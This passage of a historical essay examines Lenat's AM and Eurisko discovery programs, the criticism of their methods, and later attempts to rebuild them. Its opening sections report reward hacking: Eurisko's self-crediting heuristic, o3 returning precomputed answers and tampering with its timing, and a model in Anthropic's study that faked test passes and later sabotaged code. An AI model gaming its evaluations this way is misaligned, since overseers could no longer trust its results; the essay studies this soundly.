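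Yampolskiy knew of only two historical examples of wireheading by machines, both from Eurisko. One was the self-crediting rule. For the other, he quotes Lenat describing nights when Eurisko changed its own standards so that making no errors counted as much as making productive discoveries. It could then meet its goal by doing nothing until morning. Yampolskiy cites Lenat's 1983 work for this, but the passage doesn't appear in *EURISKO*, and its source is unclear. If the quotation is genuine, this fault differs from H59's because Eurisko changed the standard, whereas H59 falsified the evidence. Protected scoring code should prevent that sort of change to the standard.

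"Parasite" describes H59 better than "wireheading" does, because H59 was one small part of the program and gained by harming the program's search. In wireheading, a whole animal gets its own reward, as when a rat presses a lever, so that term fits the idle nights better.

Yampolskiy expected that putting the reward function out of a system's reach would work for early AI systems, but he gave three reasons why it might fail for a superintelligent one. The restriction might limit what the system can do, the system might break the protection or get someone else to, and the system might pressure its designers if it realised what they had done. Eurisko gives some support to the first reason, through Miller and Drexler's complaint about lost flexibility, but no evidence on the other two, which require a system that can reason about its designers.

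DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna later included Eurisko's self-crediting rule in a public list of specification gaming examples that she began in 2018. Most of the systems on the list are far more recent than Eurisko. A LessWrong article on Eurisko compares such heuristics to viruses and places the episode during the Traveller runs, which is probably too late, judging by the numbering.

### Models that exploit their tests

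Modern language models have also exploited the code that scores them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described several cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one, METR asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast version of a program. The model found the correct answer that the scoring code had already computed, returned it, and interfered with the measurement of its program's running time.

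Like H59, o3 took credit for a result that something else had produced, and in both cases a suspiciously high score was a reason to look closer. But o3 worked out its method during the task, using what it could find out about the scoring code. METR also found that models could recognise that users did not want this sort of behaviour, and that they disavowed it when asked.

Nothing in Lenat's account suggests that H59 had any such understanding. Its condition referred to high Worth, and its action wrote a name in a list. It contained no description of Lenat, of what he wanted, or of how the entry would affect its own score. Writing its name raised its Worth, and Eurisko kept it because of that increase. Miller and Drexler make a similar point about genes, which evolution selects as though they had a motive to reproduce, though they have no motives.

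Training is a closer comparison than a single test. In reinforcement learning, a developer's software scores a model's attempts and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied what happens when some of those scores are undeserved. Their model could, for example, end a test program early with the signal for success, so that the test appeared to have passed. The training rewarded such tricks, and the model used them more. As with H59, a faulty measure strengthened the behaviour that exploited it. This strengthening doesn't require the model to understand that anyone is scoring it.

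The researchers had given their model documents describing such tricks beforehand, so the experiment doesn't show how easily a model would find them unaided. Its main result was that once the model had learned to exploit its tests, it behaved worse in other situations too, including by sabotaging research code. Eurisko has no counterpart to this result, because H59 could only do the one thing written in its slots. Once Lenat understood what that was, he knew everything H59 would do.

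## Lenat and Brown's explanation of why the programs appeared to work

Most of the heuristics Eurisko wrote were useless rather than parasitic like H59. Of the 298 variants it made by applying H13 to itself, only two looked more useful than the original. AM had done much better with mathematics, where a small edit to a definition often produced an idea that mathematicians already valued. Lenat and John Seely Brown, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, tried to explain the difference. They published *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* as a five-page conference paper in 1983 and a longer article with the same title in 1984. Lenat's 1983 paper *EURISKO* contains a worked example and the main figures.

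Lenat originally credited AM's success to its heuristics. He thought AM eventually stalled because it couldn't discover new heuristics for the new subjects it had reached. The obvious remedy was to have an AM-like program explore heuristics as one more subject. When that went badly, Lenat and Brown concluded that Lenat had misjudged why AM worked. They now gave much of the credit to representation, the form in which the program stored its ideas.

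### Small edits to small predicates

AM stored the definition of each concept as a single Lisp predicate. To show how AM changed such definitions, Lenat used SetOfSets, the concept of a set whose members are all sets:

```
(λ (s)
  (AND (Apply* (Defn Set) s)
       (EVERY s (Defn Set))))
```

The top line introduces a function with one input, s. (Defn Set) fetches the test for being a set. The code applies that test to s, then to every member of s, and returns true if they all pass.

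To generalise SetOfSets, AM could replace Set with List in both places. The new code tests whether s is a list and whether every member of s is a list. AM treated this code as defining a concept similar to SetOfSets but more general, and created a record for it without checking that the change made sense. It might later look for examples and conjectures. The new concept, "a list of lists", is meaningful. For instance, ((3 3) (5)) is a list of lists but not a set of sets, because a set can't contain the same member twice.

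Other small edits to this code work too. Only the top row of this table is Lenat's example:

| Edit | Resulting concept |
|---|---|
| Replace Set with List in both places | A list of lists |
| Replace Set with List in the upper condition only | A list whose members are all sets |
| Replace Set with List in the lower condition only | A set whose members are all lists |
| Replace EVERY with SOME | A set with at least one set among its members |
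| Delete the lower condition | A set, which AM already had |
| Delete the upper condition | Anything whose members are all sets, with a possible error if s is a number |

Four of the six results are new and make sense, so even a program that edited this code blindly would do quite well.

Lenat concluded that AM had really been exploring "small Lisp predicates" and then finding out which mathematical concept each one defined, rather than exploring the concepts directly. Its basic operations were ordinary ways of altering Lisp code, such as composing two functions, substituting one function for another or removing an input. These happened to match things mathematicians do. The squaring rule, for example, amounts to giving both inputs in the code for multiplication the same name. Lenat attributed the match to several people, including John McCarthy, who created Lisp, and Alonzo Church, the logician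 whose notation for functions McCarthy borrowed. He wrote that, seen this way, AM's success looked "much more like a fluke".

Lenat and Brown described the underlying issue as the relationship between form, meaning the text of a definition, and content, meaning the idea that text expresses. AM edited the text, and this worked as long as a small change to it usually made a small, sensible change to the idea.

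AM's starting concepts also helped. They included the bag, a collection in which order doesn't matter but repeats count. Addition needs this, since 3 + 3 + 5 gives the same total in any order but a different total if one 3 is dropped. Lenat conceded that AM's discovery of arithmetic had little significance, because the program started with the natural way to represent the things arithmetic works on.

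### Why long definitions broke the method

Lenat called brevity a key attribute in "asemantic" exploration, in which a program changes code without knowing what it means. With 100 words to choose from, there are 10,000 possible two-word expressions and a trillion six-word ones. If the useful ideas are among the two-word expressions, even a program without this knowledge will find them often.

AM had better odds than that because it modified definitions that already worked. But long definitions are also harder to modify successfully, because a change in one place often needs a matching change elsewhere. If a program can make 1,000 different edits to a definition and one is useful by itself, it has 1,000 possibilities to try. If the only useful change requires two edits together, it has about 500,000 pairs to try. Lenat made a similar point about large programs, which he described as thousands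 of pieces in "a kind of unstable equilibrium". A random change to one piece is much more likely to cause an error than to produce anything new.

As AM built new concepts out of old ones, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and its hit rate (the share of new concepts that turned out to be useful) fell. Lenat listed four things that could have helped:

- New operations for combining and mutating definitions, which he didn't expect anyone to find very often.
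- New heuristics to guide the choice of mutations, which was Eurisko's original purpose.
- New slots, or a different set of programming primitives, that would make the definitions short again.
- A good interface to a human expert, who could work alongside the program.

Lenat thought the new slots and the human expert were the most powerful and plausible of these options. But there were no experts on Traveller fleets or high-rise chips, so that left the new slots. He wrote that he hadn't considered this option until 1979, three years after he began Eurisko.

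### From 60 lines to 3

Lenat's first attempts to make heuristics work on one another gave terrible results "time after time". Each heuristic looked like a unit, but everything it did was in two slots, IF and THEN, and many of these contained more than a page of code. AM's method had broken down once mathematical definitions reached half a page. With heuristics, then, the program was already past that point when it started. (Lenat noted that Saul Amarel, in a 1968 paper on how to represent problems, had predicted both the difficulty and its solution remarkably well.)

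To solve this, Lenat's team looked through the IF and THEN slots for code that many heuristics shared. Many heuristics, for instance, printed a message near the end of their run, so the team created a slot called ThenFinallyPrint and moved the print commands into it. The team could also shorten these commands, because the slot's definition now supplied the details they had in common. They repeated this for other kinds of test and action until no general IF or THEN slot remained. After that, code that fitted none of the existing slots was a sign that the program needed a new one.

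The average piece of code in a slot shrank from 60 lines to 3. A heuristic's contents now occupied dozens of slots, so the whole heuristic did not become twenty times shorter, but each mutation now changed a small piece of code whose purpose was known. An entry in the slot ThenDefineNewConcepts, for example, was always a series of calls to routines that create units. It usually copied an existing unit with some changes and took about ten seconds for each new unit. With this information, which a page of undivided code doesn't provide, a program can choose edits that leave the entry valid.

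Lenat reported that the old mutations then began to produce a high percentage of "winners" again. He gave no before-and-after counts, and the two H13 runs don't suggest a high percentage. Few of the variants in those runs were harmful, but most either never applied or did nothing new. Most likely, the short slots prevented many broken heuristics but did less to produce good ones.

The program also needed a steady supply of new slots, or the entries would grow long again. Lenat reported one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics Eurisko found. The ratio must have varied a lot between fields, because the mathematics runs produced 7 new slots and only 11 heuristics. It is also unclear how many of the slots Eurisko created itself. Lenat described the method as one that "we (and EURISKO)" used, and wrote elsewhere in the paper that the program rarely created slots for a particular field.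 In the chip work, however, when the slot for a device's terminals had become overcrowded, Eurisko proposed one slot for inputs and another for groups of terminals in which exactly one could be an output.

### Which fields suit a discovery program

Lenat drew up a list of conditions that a field should meet if a program is to make discoveries in it:

1. People have explored it as little as possible. Set theory is a poor choice, graph theory is better, and high-rise chips are better still. This applies even to researchers who only want to study how discovery works, because a mature field comes with a ready-made representation that makes discovery look easier than it is.
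2. The program can carry out experiments or simulate them. Exobiology, the study of life beyond Earth, is almost unexplored but fails this test. A simulator also limits what the program can find. From a simulation of Newton's physics it might recover Newton's laws, or Lagrange's version of them, but not Einstein's.
3. The space of possibilities is too large for a person to search by hand, but not too large for heuristics. About one in 500 plausible chip designs was interesting, which Lenat thought suitable. At one in a billion the task would have been hopeless in the 1980s, and at one in five nobody would need an AI program.
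4. It has many objects and operations, of many kinds, with many relations among them.
5. It has plenty of good heuristics and no good algorithms. Propositional calculus, the logic of AND, OR and NOT, is unsuitable because it has few heuristics and people already know them.
6. It has heuristics for generating candidates, discarding bad ones early and evaluating the results. An algorithm may do one or two of these jobs, but not all three.
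7. The language for storing concepts suits the operations that change them.

Lenat called the condition about language one of the most crucial, and said he had reached it only recently. The operations that combine and mutate concepts are much the same in every field, so nearly all the adapting has to happen in the language. If the operations work best on pieces of code two lines long, for example, each slot should hold about two lines. He now considered a suitable representation even more necessary than discovering new heuristics.

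He thought the same conditions, taken to extremes, also made a field suitable for discovering heuristics. If a field is so new that it has no rules of thumb, any useful ones the program finds will be welcome.

According to Lenat, Eurisko's two most productive fields, Traveller and chip design, came closest to meeting all the conditions. Elementary mathematics met the condition about language but not the one about being unexplored.

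The fit is less impressive than it looks, because Lenat had derived the conditions from these same successes and failures. He called the argument "admittedly circular" and wrote that only future work with Eurisko, in new fields and more deeply in its existing ones, could test it. A good test would have been to rate several untried fields against the list and publish the ratings before running the program. Lenat instead planned to concentrate on high-rise chips, the field that already fitted best, and in 1984 he started Cyc.

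### Was it Lisp, the operations or the heuristics?

If Lenat and Brown are right, much of the credit for AM's discoveries belongs to the people who designed its representation. That means McCarthy and Church for Lisp, and Lenat for the records and the starting concepts. The chip team had likewise discounted Eurisko's MOSFET because their own language had made it easy to find. Lisp seems to have made arithmetic easy to find, though nobody designed it to do so.

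This explanation is more modest than Lenat's original one, and it implies a harder task for a program meant to improve itself. Better heuristics won't sustain its progress for long unless it also keeps revising the language in which it writes them. Lenat wrote that the match between Eurisko's language and its heuristics had come about "partly by design and partly by evolution".

Lenat also considered an explanation less favorable to AM, that its heuristics seemed general and obvious only because they encoded known mathematics, which has shaped people's intuitions about what is worth studying. He strongly believed this was wrong and regarded Eurisko as a good test, since rules that help design chips and warships can't just be encoded mathematics. The symmetry heuristic's success with chips supports him, but it shows only that some of the rules were general. AM could still have reached prime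 numbers through other rules that had the answer more or less built in.

Two experiments would help to separate these explanations:

- Keep AM's Lisp definitions, but choose the edits at random instead of using heuristics. If Lisp did most of the work, a fair share of the results should still be useful. If the heuristics contained the mathematics, very few should be.
- Keep the heuristics, but rewrite the definitions in a language in which the same concepts take half a page each. If Lisp did most of the work, the hit rate should collapse. If the heuristics did, it should largely survive.

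Nobody had done this kind of work by October 1987, according to a message that Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, sent to a mailing list for AI researchers. In the message, *Lenat's AM program* (Dietterich, 1987), he complained that more than ten years after AM, the field still didn't understand why it had worked. He proposed that AM's operations for creating concepts had simply generated a space full of interesting mathematics. If so, a brute-force search with those operations would take longer than AM's guided search, but not hopelessly longer, and the heuristics would not be important. Lisp wouldn't be important either, because Dietterich believed AM had very rarely used mutation.

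Dietterich's evidence came from Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon. Shen had devised a set of operations that found addition, multiplication, squaring, square roots, logarithms and several other functions by brute force, without altering the internal code of the concepts they started from. This counts against the view that the text of the Lisp definitions was essential. However, Shen knew what AM had found when he devised the operations, so he could have chosen them, deliberately or not, because they led to the same results. Prime numbers also aren't among the results Dietterich listed.

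How often AM used mutation depends partly on what counts as mutation. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, agreed with Lenat that a discovery program needs a close match between the form of its concepts and their meaning, and added that it must be able to build further concepts from those it creates. In Haase's account, AM reached prime numbers after finding that some factorisations were pairs. It defined these as a new concept, then examined which numbers had them. This combines two existing ideas without changing the code of either. But in Lisp, combining them this way means joining their predicates with AND, which is one of the edits Lenat had in mind.

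Mutation in the narrow sense could have been rare and still indispensable, because AM's concept of number depended on at least one such mutation, the one that turned "identical" into "equally long".

The two sides were closer than Dietterich suggested. Lenat also thought AM had succeeded because useful concepts lay close together, and he wrote that this depended on the operations as well as the representation. They disagreed about how much Lisp and the heuristics had contributed, and neither side had measured this.

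### When a language model proposes the changes

Lenat's argument for brevity applies to programs that edit code without regard to its meaning. Researchers now often use large language models to propose the edits, and training on vast amounts of existing code has taught these models which changes tend to make sense.

*CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system. A language model receives a program and some instructions, often with the program's recent ancestors and several other successful programs for inspiration. It selects a stretch of code and writes a replacement. The system runs the new program, scores it and uses the better programs as starting points for later rounds. The team let the model decide how to combine ideas from different programs because "directly splicing code often breaks syntax and semantics". Lenat had the same problem with his page-long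 heuristics.

CodeEvolve edits complete programs rather than two-line predicates, yet it matched or beat AlphaEvolve, a similar system from Google DeepMind, on 5 of 9 mathematical problems. It set a new record on one of them, which involves packing 32 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. This is consistent with Lenat and Brown's argument that something has to supply knowledge of which changes are sensible. Lenat put that knowledge into the slots, whereas CodeEvolve gets most of it from the language model.

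Even edits that take account of what the code means may not introduce new ideas. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined more than 10,000 edits from 121 runs of four systems of this kind. The runs covered 16 problems in mathematics and competitive programming, and each lasted 100 rounds. A language model sorted the edits into nine types, and its labels exactly matched a human's for about three-quarters of a sample of 200 edits.

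The most common edits adjusted numerical constants. Changes to a program's overall structure were more likely to raise its score, but the systems made them less often. About 30 percent of the lines they added were exact copies of lines they had deleted. The best program was typically only four to six steps from the starting one, so most of the 100 rounds were spent on branches that contributed nothing to it. Many of these edits, like most of H13's variants, were harmless but achieved very little.

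Neither study compares a language model with a blind mutator on the same programs, so they don't show how much the model's knowledge of code contributes. The objection that Lenat considered for AM also applies to them, because a language model has learned much known mathematics. Pelleriti and colleagues accept that a high score may come from recombining ideas already in the model, tuning constants, or overfitting to the scoring program, rather than from a new algorithm. To distinguish these causes, they rerun parts of a search with one thing changed. For example, they tune only the constants of a single program from the middle of a run and see how much of the final gain this recovers. In 1987, Dietterich had asked for this kind of follow-up on AM.

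## The dispute over what AM did by itself

Lenat and Brown published their explanation in 1984 partly as a reply to critics. The British computer scientists Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna had struggled to work out from Lenat's thesis how AM produced its results. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* printed their paper, *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (Ritchie and Hanna, 1984), directly before the reply.

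They also criticized how researchers in general reported their work. Much of the field, they wrote, consisted of building large, impressive-looking programs without always stating the theory behind them, which left others no stable base for further research. They accepted that AM's performance was impressive but found its techniques "somewhat obscure".

Lenat had seen the criticism by October 1982, when he drafted a reply. He wrote that he strongly agreed with its moral and only wished the dissected program had been someone else's. Rereading his seven-year-old code sent shivers down his spine. He thought he could settle most of the detailed questions, but said he wouldn't address the plea for better reporting standards. He therefore left the general charge largely uncontested, and the argument was about how badly it damaged AM.

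### A simple loop with complicated rules

In his thesis, Lenat described AM as repeatedly taking the top task from its agenda and trying to carry it out, and added, "This is the whole control structure!" Everything else was supposed to be in the heuristics, which he printed in English in an appendix. Ritchie and Hanna tried to fit the printed rules to the loop and kept finding gaps. Lenat's draft answered them one at a time:

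| Difficulty | Lenat's answer in 1982 |
|---|---|
| It was unclear how AM handled its "Suggest" rules, which propose new tasks | They were in one big list. AM ran them all whenever the priority of the top task fell below a slowly changing threshold. Their location in the program had changed from month to month |
| The rules for judging interest belonged with the rules for filling in Worth | Correct. He wished he had thought of it |
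| Some headings in the appendix didn't fit the scheme for storing rules | The headings were sloppy, and the critics had guessed the real locations |
| Some rules began "After trying to…", which a test of the current situation can't detect | AM ran the rules for each task twice and kept a detailed trace, so a rule could check what the others had already found |
| The printed rules lacked their first condition | He had left it out to avoid repeating the section heading in every rule |

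Lenat confirmed that Ritchie and Hanna had guessed right in each case, and argued that the thesis therefore "wasn't TOO sloppy". This is partly fair, since a careful reader could reconstruct these details and none of them suggests that AM's results were false. But Ritchie and Hanna could not check their guesses without Lenat, because only he had the code.

Lenat was firmer about the control loop, insisting that it worked as he had reported and that only some of the rules were complicated. This answers a narrow version of the objection, but the one-sentence description of the loop leaves out the threshold and the second pass through the rules, which also determine what the program runs next. Attributing the complexity to the rules doesn't help much either, because AM was supposed to show that a few hundred fairly simple, general rules could guide discovery. If some of those rules were large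 programs, readers needed to see them.

### How many heuristics AM had

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 250 | Heuristics, according to the summary of the thesis |
| 242 | Heuristics in the appendix, according to the introduction to the thesis |
| 243 | The total in Lenat's later papers |
| About 150 | Separate pieces of Lisp code, according to the 1982 draft |
| Fewer than 50 | Rules left after Lenat, Simon and Bledsoe removed the redundant ones |

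The difference between 242 and 250 is trivial, but the drop to 150 is important. Lenat explained that three rules for finding examples of something might work together, so he had coded them as one "moderately large lump" and printed them as three. If every lump held three rules, about 46 lumps would account for nearly 140 of the 243 rules, more than half.

Lenat acknowledged in *Evaluating AM* (1978), a revised chapter of his thesis, that the heuristics were often interwoven in large pieces of program, so he couldn't trace what each one contributed. By 1982 he thought researchers had learned from AM and other programs of its time, such as the medical expert system MYCIN, to keep rules separate in the code as well as on paper.

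*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) still uses the larger number, describing AM as relying on a curated set of 243 heuristics. This is a reasonable count of the ideas Lenat put into the program, but a reader could easily mistake it for a count of independent parts.

### The steps that wrote code

The critics also listed several steps that they found obscure, some of which Lenat had called "hacks". He replied that these steps were central to how AM worked. He wrote that a fundamental source of its power was "the synthesis and empirical testing of tiny Lisp programs". He had used "hack" to mean knowledge about writing code in Interlisp, and he denied that any of it was specific to mathematics or to the results he wanted.

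This was his largest concession, because the thesis abstract had credited a body of heuristic rules and didn't mention programs that write programs. The draft cited two 1975 papers for details. At least one, the Beings paper, describes his earlier system, so it can't document how AM wrote its code.

AM's route to numbers shows how much such a step could contain. *Results* (1978), another revised chapter, lists the tasks in one run. After AM had loosened its test for equality into a test for equal size, it applied an operation called Canonize to the two tests. Canonize looks for a standard form such that two structures pass the looser test exactly when their standard forms pass the stricter one. Here the standard form replaces every element with the symbol T and ignores order. The lists (A B C) and (X Y Z) both become the bag (T T T), which can stand for the number 3. Combining (T T) with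 (T T T) gives (T T T T T), which corresponds to adding 2 and 3.

The list of tasks includes only a brief description of the crucial step, in which AM "eventually synthesizes" the function that makes the standard form. Lenat had supplied the concept Canonize with its own heuristics. He published English versions of those heuristics, so the general approach was public. How AM got from the English idea to a working function was much less clear, and Lenat himself said that much of the program's power lay in that step.

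Some printed rules are also too vague to program as written. Rule 218 depends on whether two expressions are "structurally similar", and rule 129 replaces one value with a "very similar" one. Anyone who rebuilt AM would have to define similarity, and the definition could determine whether either rule ever led to anything.

In the published reply, Lenat and Brown sorted the objections into four categories. They considered omitted heuristics the most serious and miscommunication the most common. Most of the questions in the 1982 draft fall under miscommunication, and they did little harm to AM once Lenat had answered them. But Lenat had said the thesis appendix contained all the heuristics he explicitly gave AM. If some were missing, even someone who understood the thesis perfectly would have built a different program from it.

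### Names, hints and algorithms from the user

While AM ran, a user at the terminal could name a concept, ask for an explanation or tell the program that one subject was more interesting than another. How much these interventions contributed to AM's results is a separate question from whether Lenat described the rules properly.

Naming was the user's most common intervention. In the run described in *Results*, AM called one of its new operations Self-Times, and the user renamed it Squaring. The user also renamed the bags of Ts Numbers and supplied the names Doubling, Halving, "unique factorization theorem" and "Goldbach's conjecture". These names gave AM none of mathematicians' knowledge, because it couldn't connect the word "Numbers" with counting. They affected readers more, because "AM discovered numbers" means much more to them than "AM defined the set of bags containing only T".

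Naming may also have influenced the search. AM's second heuristic raised the priority of tasks about any concept the user had recently mentioned. If renaming a concept counted as mentioning it, AM would have spent more time on whatever the user recognised as important. Lenat doesn't seem to have compared runs with and without names. (The one effect of renaming he did report was a bug. If the user renamed the concept that AM was working on, there was a 5 percent chance of an infinite loop.)

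Lenat wrote in his thesis that all its discoveries and timings came from "totally unguided runs". He had also tried guiding AM, and estimated that the best possible guidance from a user could make it two or three times as fast. Elsewhere he put the speedup at about a factor of two and added that guidance produced a few discoveries AM wouldn't otherwise have made. He considered such help unfair, because the user knew in advance which direction would succeed.

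A user's hints could change the order of AM's work, but they couldn't replace missing knowledge. When a user told AM that sets were more interesting than numbers, it went on producing elementary facts about finite sets, such as De Morgan's laws, and never reached infinite sets.

The statement about unguided runs also has at least one exception, which Lenat reported himself. AM had defined the numbers that are the sum of two primes in exactly one way, then stopped exploring them. Lenat repeated the session with a user who told AM to continue. This led AM to a small result, that the odd numbers of this kind are exactly those that are 2 more than a prime. (An odd sum needs one even prime, and 2 is the only one.)

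A more serious difficulty is that *Results* says AM received no help from the user in perhaps its best overall run, yet the same list of tasks records three algorithms that the user supplied. These were for finding square roots, finding all the ways to factor a number, and listing a number's divisors. AM already had methods for all three, but they were slow.

Two of the user's three algorithms were for steps that led AM to prime numbers. AM combined factorisations to get divisors, then sorted numbers by how many divisors they had, which isolated the primes. The user's algorithms didn't contain the idea of a prime, and AM had found many examples of divisors before it received the faster method. But the algorithms let AM collect evidence more quickly just before one of its best-known discoveries. "No help" is therefore accurate only if it means nobody chose AM's next task.

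Lenat also chose which run to print, and he said openly that he had picked a good one. It was better than average, though it missed AM's few very best discoveries, and it took place in two stages because AM ran out of space. A full run needed about an hour of processor time, and the whole project used about 500 hours. Much of that time went on debugging, but Lenat still had plenty of runs to choose from.

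### The edited transcript

The best-known excerpt in the thesis shows AM discovering primes, unique factorisation and Goldbach's conjecture. Lenat told readers that he had removed irrelevant tasks and "touched up" some of the wording and layout, but had kept the spirit of each phrase. For example, the excerpt refers to numbers "with 2 divisors", whereas AM had defined them as the numbers that its divisor operation maps to a two-element set. Lenat pointed out this translation in a note, and he put unedited output in an appendix.

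One line is harder to explain as a change of wording. AM examines all the ways to write a number as a sum, and the printed list for 6 includes 6 on its own. AM's first conjecture is then that such a list never contains a number on its own, which it supposedly checked against every known example. That check would have ruled out the conjecture. Lenat probably made a slip while rewriting the output, though AM may have had a bug.

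The excerpt also makes AM look more articulate than it was. The program predicts that Goldbach's conjecture will be "cute but useless", and when the user asks why, it prints a paragraph of reasons. These amount to a rule that Eurisko later derived from its slots, which is to look for conjectures that connect a concept with the ideas used to define it. The argument is good, but Lenat warned that most of AM's phrases were "mere tokens". According to a footnote, one of AM's few metarules had attached this advice to primes when AM created them.

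Yet when Lenat described Eurisko's version of the rule, he wrote that AM had no such rule. Perhaps the rule in AM was so narrow that he no longer counted it, or perhaps he had forgotten it. It is impossible to tell which from the transcript alone, because Lenat edited it.

### What Lenat supplied before the run

Even when no user intervened, AM depended on 115 concepts and a set of heuristics that Lenat had chosen. He recognised the problem and proposed a strict test, which counted an idea as new only if neither he nor the user had known it beforehand. His heuristics might "unconsciously encode a path" to an idea he already knew, and a user's guidance might lead AM to one the user already knew.

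Numbers, primes and Goldbach's conjecture all fail this test. Lenat listed two ideas that passed. One was numbers with more divisors than any smaller number, such as 12, which has six. AM defined these numbers, factored them and found a regularity. Lenat developed a small theory about them by hand, and later learned that the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had defined the same numbers in 1915 and found the same regularity.

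The other idea applied Goldbach's conjecture to geometry. Any angle up to 180 degrees is within one degree of the sum of two angles that each measure 0, 1 or a prime number of degrees. Lenat admitted that this was esoteric at best.

These two cases are the best evidence that AM could surprise its author. Lenat hadn't wanted it to spend so much time on numbers with many divisors, because he wrongly thought primes were far more valuable. But he wrote that the best examples of AM's work reached "full fruition" only when a human developed them. He later gave himself about 60 percent of the credit for Traveller, but he never divided the credit for AM by percentage.

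Lenat also judged AM's output. Of the roughly 200 concepts it defined, he considered about 130 acceptable, including two dozen significant ones, and called the rest "real losers". In the 1978 revision, he reported that AM's own Worth scores had ended up far lower for the losers than for the winners in all but two cases. This agreement between AM's scores and his judgments is not fully independent, because he had also written the heuristics that adjusted Worth.

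The geometry work began as a test of whether AM's heuristics were general. Lenat added points, lines, angles and triangles, with an equality test for each, but no new heuristics. AM derived parallel lines and congruent and similar triangles. It also kept rediscovering a relation that Lenat knew no common name for, between two triangles that share an angle and have parallel sides opposite it.

This is a good reply to anyone who suspects that the rules could lead only to arithmetic. Nearly half of the rules, 121 of 250, applied to any concept. But many of the geometric ideas, like numbers, came from loosening a test for equality, and Lenat had supplied the equality tests. He probably made the rules general and then chose starting concepts on which they would work well. He came close to saying so in *Evaluating AM*, where he wrote that the heuristics and the choice of starting concepts in some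 sense "encode" AM's discoveries.

### Experiments that Lenat ran and didn't run

AM's critics often say that nobody tested why it worked. In fact Lenat ran several experiments for the thesis:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Start every concept with a Worth of 200 | The same major discoveries in the same order, but each took about three times as long |
| Keep every Worth at 200 throughout | The delay grew, to about five times |
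| Choose randomly among the top 20 or so tasks | Each major discovery took about three times as long |
| Alternate between the top task and a random one | The rate of discovery fell by less than half |
| Choose randomly from all tasks, discard none, and start every Worth at 200 | At least a hundred times slower, with no apparent direction |
| Remove the concept of equality | AM never found numbers |
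| Add an operation that forms every pair of elements from two sets | AM found multiplication by a new route first and spent more time on it |

The first four experiments suggest that ranking the tasks mostly saved time. Without the ranking, AM still reached its major results, but it looked much less sensible, and people found its leaps from subject to subject annoying. People who judged AM's intelligence by watching it may have been impressed more by the order in which it did its tasks than by the work itself.

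The figure for completely random choice, a hundredfold slowdown, is probably an estimate. A run usually took an hour, so repeating one at that rate would have taken 100 hours, a fifth of all the processor time the project used. Even with random choice, heuristics had proposed every task on the agenda, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened without them.

Removing the concept of equality had the clearest result, because it blocked AM's only route to numbers. AM had more than one route to other concepts. For example, it also reached primes by finding that numbers are sums of smaller numbers, trying the same idea with multiplication, and collecting the numbers that are not products of smaller numbers.

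Lenat put off systematically removing heuristics until AM was more developed. He expected to learn little from it, since he had added some rules to fix particular faults and AM had never used others. He also pointed out that there were far too many combinations to test. But removing one rule at a time would have taken about 242 runs of an hour or two each, or roughly 240 to 480 hours, which was no more than he had already spent. The real obstacle was that the rules were tangled together in the code. The 150 lumps therefore affected more than presentation, because they prevented the experiment that would have shown which rules AM needed.

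Dietterich complained in 1987 that Lenat had given three explanations for AM's success and its limits. The first two were the heuristics and the representation, and a 1987 paper Lenat wrote with Edward Feigenbaum added a lack of everyday knowledge. No one had rigorously tested any of the three. Dietterich called AM "a methodological failure", though he agreed that its behaviour was interesting and novel.

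It was a little unfair of him not to mention the experiments in the thesis, but he was right on the main point. Lenat had varied the scores, the agenda and a few concepts, but not the heuristics to which he gave most of the credit.

*The Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (1990), a collection edited by Derek Partridge and Yorick Wilks, reprinted Ritchie and Hanna's criticism. In *Learning from AM* (1991), Ritchie observed that AM had attracted much attention but that very little later work built on it. He thought the reasons AM had seemed so astonishing, and had proved so hard to replicate or extend, held general lessons about artificial intelligence research.

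The lack of successors to AM is weak evidence about the program itself, since researchers abandon good ideas for many reasons, including fashion and money. It is better evidence for the charge that the published accounts of AM were incomplete, because people have trouble extending a program when they aren't told part of what made it work, even if every reported result was genuine.

*Discovery of Invariants through Automated Theory Formation* (2011) gives Lenat more credit, saying that despite the methodological criticism, he showed that people can formalise heuristics for mathematical discovery. The paper uses HR, a later program by Simon Colton that invents concepts, makes conjectures about them and tries to prove or disprove them. HR's success in number theory and algebra supports the general idea behind AM, although it can't show how AM itself reached a particular result.

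Lenat's explanations couldn't remove the doubts about AM's code. He said that his hacks contained nothing specific to mathematics, that the large lumps of code did only what the printed rules described, and that the loop was as simple as he had reported. Ritchie and Hanna couldn't check these claims in 1984, but other programmers have been able to check some of them since White_Flame found the source files in 2023.

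## Reimplementations and the recovered source code

Until the source files were found in 2023, anyone who wanted to check Lenat's claims about AM or Eurisko had to write the program again. Kenneth Haase, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), came closest. By April 1986 he had spent about a year on Cyrano, a reimplementation of Eurisko. He worked from Lenat's reports, a few conversations with Lenat, and some hours using Eurisko at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto.

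### What Cyrano reproduced

Haase's prototype copied most of Eurisko's control structure and its way of storing concepts. In 1986 Haase wrote that it had duplicated "about half of AM's reported performance". Cyrano started from set theory and reached numbers and several operations on them.

This result is some of the best evidence that AM's methods could do roughly what Lenat reported, because a second programmer got it with his own code. But Haase didn't list the results, so it is unclear which half he meant or how much help the program needed. He also knew in advance that AM had gone from sets to numbers. And since he had talked to Lenat and used Eurisko, his success doesn't refute Ritchie and Hanna's complaint that the publications alone were not enough to rebuild AM.

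Although Cyrano was modelled on Eurisko, Haase compared its results only with AM's. His 1986 and 1987 reports describe no warship or chip designs and give no example of a heuristic the program wrote. He believed that any discovery program would eventually have to study and change its own heuristics, and he designed Cyrano to do this, but he didn't report that it had succeeded.

Haase then redesigned the program, replacing units and slots with a network of types. Whenever Cyrano defined a new type, it worked out which existing types were broader or narrower. Haase also dropped the agenda's priorities. Instead, Cyrano chose a group of related tasks and did all of them, sometimes in random order.

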